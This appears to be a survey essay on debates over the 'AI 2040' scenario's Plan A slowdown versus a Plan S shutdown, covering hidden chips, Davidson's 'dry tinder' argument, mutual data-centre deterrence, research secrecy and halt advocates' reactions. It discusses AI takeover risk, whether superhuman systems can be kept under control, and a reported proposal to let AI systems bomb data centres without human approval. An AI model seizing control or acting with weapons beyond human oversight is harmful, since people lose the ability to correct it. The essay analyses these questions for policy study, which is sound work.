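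Alexander adds that the longer governments delay AI, the lower its risk should become, but the world meanwhile remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics without advanced AI to help prevent them. At some point, further delay does more harm than good. He puts that point decades rather than centuries away, so this consideration alone would allow a longer delay than Plan A's.

### Hidden chips and better ones

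No inspection would find every chip. Alexander says the project expects 1.5% of chips to stay hidden, whereas in the scenario itself each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. A government could use hidden chips to train a military AI in secret. Alexander says the project calculates that such an effort would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, and he treats that as a deadline for the whole deal.

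One branch of AI 2040 follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it should take so long when the open race would have needed only about another year and the companies were now publishing their algorithms. An author answered that the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and would use around half of them for AI research, about 200 times as many as the secret project would have.

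American officials are far from being able to count China's chips to within 1%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's estimated total of about two million. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range equal to more than half of that total.

Those chips are hidden from the United States, but the Chinese government may know about them and would have to declare them under a deal. Inspectors would also have access to Chinese sites and sales records that outside researchers cannot see. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore a better guide to how hard the first year's count would be than to how many chips would stay hidden afterward.

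Hidden chips could be a bigger problem under a shutdown (Plan S) than under a capped slowdown (Plan A). Lawful AI systems keep improving under Plan A, so a small secret project stays behind them. Under Plan S, lawful development stops while the secret project slowly advances. One author thought that even 100,000 hidden chips might then bring a strategic advantage.

A reader disagreed for several reasons. Spies would probably discover a secret project, since any government that had agreed to a shutdown would be looking hard for one. Most chips wear out after about five years, and the project could not easily replace them. A secretly built AI would also have few robots and data centres to take over, because the world would have stopped building them, whereas under Plan A there would be enormous numbers of both.

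Technical progress threatens both plans, because dangerous training will need less and less equipment and become harder for inspectors to find. Alexander thinks governments could slow this progress with little sacrifice, but could stop it only through authoritarian measures or by slowing economic growth overall.

AI 2040 makes its shutdown plan, Plan S, weaker than it has to be. According to one reader, Plan S lets factories expand and chip research continue, so the race would restart with far more computing power than it had when it stopped. MIRI's draft, by contrast, restricts research into faster AI chips.

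Another reader proposed a harsher shutdown, in which governments would destroy the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the deal failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and could negotiate a new deal in that time. A third reader argued that rebuilding would be slow, citing reports that China, after years of trying and with help from former employees of the Dutch manufacturer, had a prototype of the key machine that had not yet produced a working chip. One of the authors called the proposal "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but was not sure. So the argument that a shutdown would end where it began is much stronger against Plan S as written than against a shutdown that also destroyed the factories and machines.

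### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson thinks Plan A could leave the world worse off than it started. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he imagines people who stop a fire at their city's gates and then build huge wooden structures inside the city to help them study the fire. If the fire gets in, it will burn much faster than before. Plan A pauses the world just short of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster, and then fills the world with the chips that the explosion would run on.

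He calculates how much faster the explosion would be from the project's own figures:

1. From 2030 to 2033, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about fivefold each year. Over three years that comes to roughly 100 times.
2. One more year at that pace and six slower ones multiply it by about 100 again by 2040, which makes it 10,000 times the stock of 2030.
3. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.
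4. By 2033 there have been two tenfold increases, so the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 there have been four, and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, or about 600 times.

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The third step is the least certain, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would be 4 times faster in 2033 and 16 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would take three months in 2033 or about three weeks in 2040, which would still leave governments little time to react.

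Besides using its chips, a government that broke the deal could immediately start using algorithms that companies had published but regulators had judged too dangerous to use. It could also put millions of expert-level AI systems to work on developing the next generation. Because Plan A spreads AI widely, more countries and companies could try this. Each would have a reason to move first, knowing that a rival might reach superintelligence within a week.

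How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race already was. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can barely raise the risk. But if the risk of extinction is only 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, Plan A would remove that shortage, and a breakdown of the plan could raise the risk enormously. Relative optimists therefore have the most reason to worry about dry tinder, even though they had the least reason to worry about fallback plans in the break-even model.

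### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Davidson raised the problem during the drafting of AI 2040, and the paper's answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. A government that broke the deal would lose its chips before it could gain much from them. In the discussion, one author defended progress through computing power on the condition that such a deterrent existed.

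Forethought lists three things that have to go right. Inspectors have to notice a violation quickly, since even a few days might be too long. The other country has to destroy the violator's chips before the violator can defend them or copy its models elsewhere. The leaders of that other country also have to be willing to give the order, and Davidson worries most that they won't be.

Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. With data centres, that fear would undermine the plan by discouraging China from responding if the United States cheated. If China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones. China would also end up further behind, because each country would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States would have far more of them. China's computing power would fall from about half of America's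 to about a tenth.

The cheating side's factories and robots would have to be destroyed along with its data centres, because it could soon use them to rebuild. By then they would make up most of the physical economy. A president would have to order this within days, perhaps on disputed evidence, and perhaps after voters had lost interest in the danger. Friedman adds that leaving data centres exposed to attack might cause the crisis it is supposed to prevent, since a government that feared losing its own might seize or attack the other side's first.

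Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but it would also give AI systems control of weapons while, under Plan A, people are still working out whether they can trust AI.

If the threat of destruction is not credible, the claim that agreements decay no longer clearly favours Plan A. At a constant risk, the deal would have about an 18% chance of failing by 2033 and a 48% chance of failing by 2040. If it failed in 2033, researchers would have had three years with better models, but they would face a race 25 times faster. If a shutdown that had also frozen the chip supply failed then, they would have learned less but would face a race at roughly the old speed. Plan A looks best if a deal lasts about ten years, long enough to finish the work but not much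 longer. If the deal fails sooner, the extra research may not be worth the extra speed, and if it lasts for generations, there is less reason to hurry. AI 2040 itself says that the choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how durable a deal would be and how hard alignment is.

Davidson would keep the slowdown but reverse its method, with governments freezing the number of chips and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. One drawback is that developers might turn to smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read, whereas Plan A's large models could keep reasoning in plain language. Another is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

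He still leans towards starting this way, because governments could change their minds. If better software proved too hard to supervise, they could add chips. Under Plan A, a government that found the deterrent did not work would have to persuade people to destroy the data centres and factories their incomes had come to depend on. A freeze on chips would also leave much less to dismantle in a later shutdown. He is unsure which method is safer and believes the authors are too.

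## How have halt advocates received plans that put a slowdown first?

Several halt advocates have praised the people who write slowdown-first plans but argued that they chose the wrong first demand. The argument began before *AI 2040* came out. In November 2025, in the discussion below MIRI's draft agreement, a supporter of a global shutdown listed where the two sides seemed to differ, and a supporter of a controlled slowdown responded to the list. Both called the slowdown Plan A, as Greenblatt had in his ranking.

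### The 2025 exchange

The slowdown supporter mainly worried that a long halt would not last. This person had helped run war games in which players acted as governments, and the agreement often broke down. The shutdown supporter asked how it broke down, which matters because a new president who distrusted China might abandon a slowdown as readily as a shutdown. War games also depend on how the players imagine governments behaving, so they are weaker evidence than the record of real treaties.

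The two also disagreed about whether stronger AI could safely help with alignment. According to the shutdown supporter, sceptics of a controlled slowdown think that a system able to do the hard parts of the research would already be too dangerous to trust. The slowdown supporter was not confident, but thought it plausible that people could control even moderately superhuman systems, at least in some fields, and get vital work out of them. If that failed, governments could stop there and turn to enhancing human intelligence.

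The slowdown supporter therefore thought MIRI's restrictions on AI research were a mistake, since they would leave alignment researchers short of capable models and computing power for experiments. Another participant replied that a halt could allow for such experiments. A government's safety researchers could apply to run a large experiment to the body running the agreement, which would ask independent experts to check the request and might even commission a data centre. This participant thought such permissions would be routine under Plan A but rare under MIRI's draft.

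Some people object that a halt has no way to end. The shutdown supporter answered that MIRI's agreement creates a body that can change the limits once somebody makes a credible case that a system is safe. The supporter saw no point in deciding the details now, since later officials will know more. The slowdown supporter replied that once that body starts approving development, the world is back under Plan A, but with less alignment research done in the meantime. The shutdown supporter agreed about the eventual goal. MIRI's writers also want people to build superintelligence eventually, after far more preparation.

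That left a narrower disagreement about how to use the early years of a deal. The slowdown supporter argued that people should give up Plan A only if they were very sure that current alignment plans were doomed, because even a few years of lead time could improve the odds considerably. This is a strong argument against racing, but it is weaker against a shutdown, which would also give people more time, unless a year spent with stronger models is more useful than a year without them.

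The shutdown supporter also suspected that Greenblatt was more willing to gamble because he thought an AI takeover might leave people alive. Greenblatt had said that this belief did not affect his strategy. Another participant pointed out that the belief couldn't affect which plan makes a takeover least likely. It would matter only to someone weighing a takeover against other bad outcomes, such as a superintelligence under one government's control.

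### Is a shutdown only a few steps further?

Slowdown supporters often say that a shutdown is harder to win politically. One shutdown supporter disagreed, arguing that campaigners for either plan would start with whatever national rules and international cooperation they could get, and build from there. In this supporter's view, a government that had carried out all of Plan A, which puts a slowdown first, would need only two or three more steps to reach a shutdown, and by then those steps would hardly seem impossible. The supporter added that Plan A might well be out of reach itself, in which case feasibility would be no reason to prefer it to a shutdown. The supporter also thought people were comparing a skilful campaign for Plan A with a clumsy one for a shutdown.

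The slowdown supporter largely gave way on this point, saying that a shutdown was probably a bit harder to win, but that even this wasn't obvious because people who dislike technology would prefer it to a plan that automates much of the economy. A reader of *AI 2040* who doubted that a pause would work later made a similar suggestion. This reader said that anger about AI already crosses party lines in the United States, and that a campaign would have a much better chance if it won over artists, writers and programmers who had lost their jobs. Those people have different concerns from AI safety researchers, so the campaign would have to change how it presented its case.

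The "few more steps" from Plan A to a halt are smallest at the start. *AI 2040*'s Plan A stops all new training in its first year, so governments could turn it into a halt simply by not resuming. By 2035 they would have to give up an economic boom and deal with an enormous stock of new chips. Someone who hopes Plan A will lead to a shutdown therefore has a reason to want the change early, before people depend on what was built during the slowdown.

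### Praise from people who want a longer stop

MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI do not seem to have taken official positions on *AI 2040*. The known responses from halt advocates come from individuals, most prominently Nate Soares of MIRI, whose comments thezvi reprinted in a survey of reactions. Soares called *AI 2040* "the best concrete vision of a positive future I've ever seen", but he doubted that Plan A would work as written. He thought people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. In his view, the honest answer would be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and people would be more likely to press on than to accept it.

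But he also thought Plan A could lead to a halt if it produced evidence that convinced world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance of working. If humanity were unusually competent and lucky, it might heed the warnings in time, so attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal". The slowdown supporter of 2025 had described nearly the same possibility, in which governments stop raising capabilities if they can't control the systems. They disagree mainly about whether anyone would actually stop. Inspectors and chip registers would make the switch easier to carry out, but the profits from AI would make governments more reluctant to order it.

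In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, who had worked on *AI 2040* for months, called it a tremendous contribution and the most detailed plan available, but not the best one. The contributor would go directly for a version of Plan S that tried to gain more than 25 years, or for a variant called Plan A*. Under Plan A*, governments would tightly restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve slowly, which in many scenarios might gain 15 to 30 years. Davidson gives much the same answer to his own "dry tinder" objection.

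A person can evidently support a longer stop and still help with a slowdown plan. The contributor valued the plan for bringing out many questions that any AI policy has to face, and did not describe the months spent on it as time taken away from pursuing a halt, though a strict critic might.

thezvi did not endorse Plan A but wanted people to study it seriously. He thinks going slower would be better if it were possible, so for him the question is what people can achieve. He also noted that the case for Plan A depends on alignment being hard enough that the world needs the plan but easy enough that researchers can finish before the deal unravels. Halt advocates mostly think alignment is harder than that. Their criticism that Plan A would turn too few losing futures into winning ones was among the most common he listed.

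### How capable is too capable?

Other readers thought Plan A would raise its cap too far. One reader could not take seriously a story in which millions of human-level AI systems exist and every new algorithm is public, yet people can still decide after ten years whether to hand over power.

In reply, a defender of the scenario divided the disagreement into two questions. The first was whether developers could keep AI systems under control until they were about as capable as top human experts. If not, governments would have to stop at a lower level. The second was whether researchers could then solve alignment within a few years, and the pause at that level would last longer if they couldn't. So a halt advocate who answers no to the first question could ask for Plan A with a much lower cap. The reader wanted a very low cap, because control might require going back to before "reasoning" models,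 which write out a chain of thought before they answer. That would rule out systems people already use.

Some people object to the world Plan A leads to as well as to the danger along the way. Another reader wanted general AI development to stop as soon as possible, with exceptions for narrow uses such as finding drugs, while the economy spent 50 to 100 years absorbing the AI of 2026. This reader doubted that most people wanted the world in the scenario, even with $1 million a year each. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a participant described handing over to AI within little more than a decade as "indescribably abhorrent". These people would still have reasons to want a halt if every technical problem were solved, so better alignment research or a lower risk estimate would not meet their objection.

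### Dismantling the chip supply chain

The most developed alternative came from the reader who wanted governments to destroy the advanced chip factories and their machines, the equipment for making those machines, and many existing AI chips. Governments would also break up the teams with this expertise so that the knowledge faded. Inspectors would then have to watch for new factories, which are far easier to find than new ideas.

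The proposer expected a huge stock market crash but thought it might be no more than twice as bad as the one Plan A would cause. Another participant replied that this underestimated the difference, because investors care much more about a 100-year delay than a ten-year one. At a real interest rate of 2%, for example, delaying a payment by ten years reduces its present value by 18%, while delaying it by 100 years reduces it by 86%. Plan A also allows a lot of growth in the meantime.

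The proposer accepted the point about a long delay but expected markets to panic at Plan A too, since it begins with a complete stop and investors couldn't be sure it would end. The proposer's revised guess was that Plan A's crash would be 30% to 50% as big as the other plan's. If so, even the milder plan would face an outcry from industry on its first day.

The proposer and a critic also disagreed about cheating. The proposer thought that two governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories would not want secret AI projects. The critic answered that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it. The proposer replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. The critic accepted this as a reason to expect compliance, but said it relied on honour rather than fear.

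One reader suggested a gentler version that would let existing chips wear out. Governments would stop production of the most precise lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, then shut down the existing machines, and perhaps buy back AI chips for other scientific work. The reader thought this would return new hardware to about the level of 2005. The treaty text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already restricts fairly old chip-making technology, at 28 nanometres and below. But such a ban would affect every kind of computer, so it would be politically much harder than a ban on AI alone.

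One response called shrinking the chip supply a promising idea whose value depended on how fast countries could rebuild the industry, and asked for an analysis. Another supporter said it would also make it safer to end a halt, because if development resumed decades later with far fewer chips, the shortage would limit how fast AI could improve.

### Should governments restrict research?

Plan A requires companies to publish nearly all their research. One critic in the same discussion considered this the plan's central mistake, because somebody might discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and limits on big data centres would then be useless. The critic wanted governments to restrict teaching and publishing about advanced methods, as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar since the Second World War. Under this proposal, researchers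 would need security clearance, and Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories, as would American officials in Chinese ones.

The critic argued that sharing has driven most progress in AI. Google, for example, published the 2017 paper on transformers, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on. If companies kept their discoveries to themselves, the field would advance more slowly. Another reader worried that published methods could turn models that are already free to download into dangerous ones. A third worried that nobody could take the knowledge back if openness proved a mistake.

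Even if inspectors' findings were not published, mutual inspection of American and Chinese laboratories could give both governments a very efficient algorithm, and either could then secretly run a superintelligence. When a participant asked how a deal could survive that, the critic did not claim that it would, and gave a 95% probability of extinction within three years even if only those two governments had the algorithm. The critic still favored secrecy because it would delay the discovery and leave time for unpredictable good luck.

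An author of *AI 2040* saw some benefit in such restrictions but feared that they would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether companies' safety claims are sound. The author was still open to them if the political will appeared and somebody could reduce the drawbacks. The critic was not reassured, because public understanding was useful mainly as a way to get the research stopped. (The critic also admitted to having only skimmed *AI 2040*, and other readers pointed out that it does try to slow the improvement of algorithms.)

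The critic had another reason to dislike Plan A. Researchers at MIRI and a few independent researchers study alignment mathematically or conceptually, and the critic thought they would have little use for large data centres for decades. Someone who trusts only that kind of research gains nothing from a plan that multiplies computing power, whereas *AI 2040* predicts that most of the benefit will come from experiments on capable models. The argument over secrecy was therefore partly about which research could solve alignment.

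MIRI's draft would restrict research, as the critic wants, but its drafters had not worked out the restrictions in detail. In November 2025, one of them told a reader that they did not have good answers about what the article on restricted research should contain, and might spend the next couple of months on it. They had by then added a list of expressly permitted work. A halt advocate who criticises Plan A for leaving research open therefore still has to say which research a halt would forbid.

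### Using a long halt to enhance people

Some halt advocates would use the extra decades to raise human intelligence, so that more capable people could take over the work on alignment. One reader who proposed this in response to *AI 2040* asked why Plan S did not mention it, and suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The reader argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations (about 45 points) lower, nobody would be having this conversation, and that a population three standard deviations higher might see options that people today cannot imagine. The reader also compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

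Plan S's author gave several reasons for leaving it out. The lesser scenarios were less detailed in general, and the subject would upset many people. The author also thought other changes could prepare the world, such as better public debate, reliable lie detectors, or requiring developers to prove their systems safe. To support the worry that smarter people might race harder, the author pointed out that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent.

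Much of the disagreement arose because the author had imagined enhancement producing a few brilliant children, while the reader meant enhancing nearly everybody. The author estimated that enhancing a whole population would take at least 40 years, which allowed for most people agreeing to it only after seeing the first enhanced children grow up.

Enhancing a smaller group might be quicker. A researcher who writes as kman thought genetic changes to embryos would quite likely work within a couple of decades and belonged in any scenario that lasts as long as Plan S. He now thought his earlier post on editing adults' genes had been far too optimistic. Another participant thought reproductive genetics would very likely add two standard deviations of IQ, or about 30 points, in the first generation, and perhaps much more. Both estimates come from people who favour the work, and nobody has tested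 them.

Even so, the children would need perhaps 25 years to grow up and train. If the technique took 20 years to develop, the halt would have to last 45 years. That is at least as long as the author's minimum for a whole population, so even the smaller project would need a very durable treaty unless the technique were developed soon.

Nobody in these exchanges opposed enhancement on principle. The 2025 slowdown supporter was sympathetic to pausing until enhancement was possible and would have liked to do that "in a good world". An *AI 2040* author said a different scenario would have been likely if brain-computer implants had seemed able to raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations.

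### Do halt advocates object to the fallbacks?

Almost all of this criticism concerns Plan A, the top tier. thezvi paraphrased the ten most common objections to *AI 2040*, and none of them is that Plans B, C and D would weaken support for a halt. Most come from people who want fewer restrictions. He added that many other objections did not fit his list, so someone may still have raised this one.

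There are other reasons not to read much into the silence. *AI 2040* describes its lower plans only briefly, and most people who discussed it at length had read it on forums where planning for several outcomes is normal. People who think publishing fallbacks is harmful may also not want to draw more attention to them.

Halt advocates can also fear that Plan A will crowd out a halt, because to them it is a compromise. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, for example, somebody wanted a bill to recommend to local politicians. The participant who dreaded a handoff to AI replied that recent momentum favoured Plan S and that people should use it to push for that plan instead, but offered no evidence of the momentum. The counterargument was that no deal against all AI progress could last for millennia, and that a later race with a stronger China would be harder. A politician who heard from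 both sides would have received different requests from constituents with nearly the same fear.

Press coverage could do more damage than the plan itself. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented Plan A's authors as saying that people could not stave off superintelligence but could slow it down. It left out their view that a full shutdown might be even better than Plan A. An official who read only that sentence would think that a group known for its warnings had ruled out a halt. Scott Alexander's advice in Astral Codex Ten might also worry campaigners. He reported that Plan A was meant as a minimum standard, so voters who hear a politician propose a ban on data centres should ask whether the politician's vision of the future is as good as Plan A's. That question could improve a campaign, but it could also count against a simple ban that was easier to pass.

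The plan asks for less than a halt, but people who oppose slowing AI still criticized it. Maxwell Tabarrok, one of the critics thezvi quotes, treated it as another call to pause until somebody worked out what to do. Larsen, one of the plan's authors, answered, "We recommend scaling quickly to AIs that are as capable as top human experts", and pausing only then. Tabarrok still saw buying time as the plan's main recommendation. A halt advocate could take Larsen's reply as a warning, since he responded to pressure by stressing how much development the plan allows.

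Some people outside the halt movement were willing to consider the plan. Boaz Barak of OpenAI did not agree with all of it but loved its emphasis on openness. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was unsure whether superintelligence was coming soon and was open to a slowdown or a pause. He suggested that optimists and pessimists agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally bad pandemic, that would make both sides more willing to slow down or stop. Optimists could accept such an agreement because they would not expect the signs to appear. In reply, thezvi asked who would make the agreement and why anyone would keep it, given how often people have rushed past supposed red lines.

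Nobody in these discussions named a donor, a volunteer or a vote that a halt campaign had lost or gained because of Greenblatt's plans or *AI 2040*. Soares's hope that a slowdown might persuade leaders to stop and the fear that they might settle for one are both predictions.
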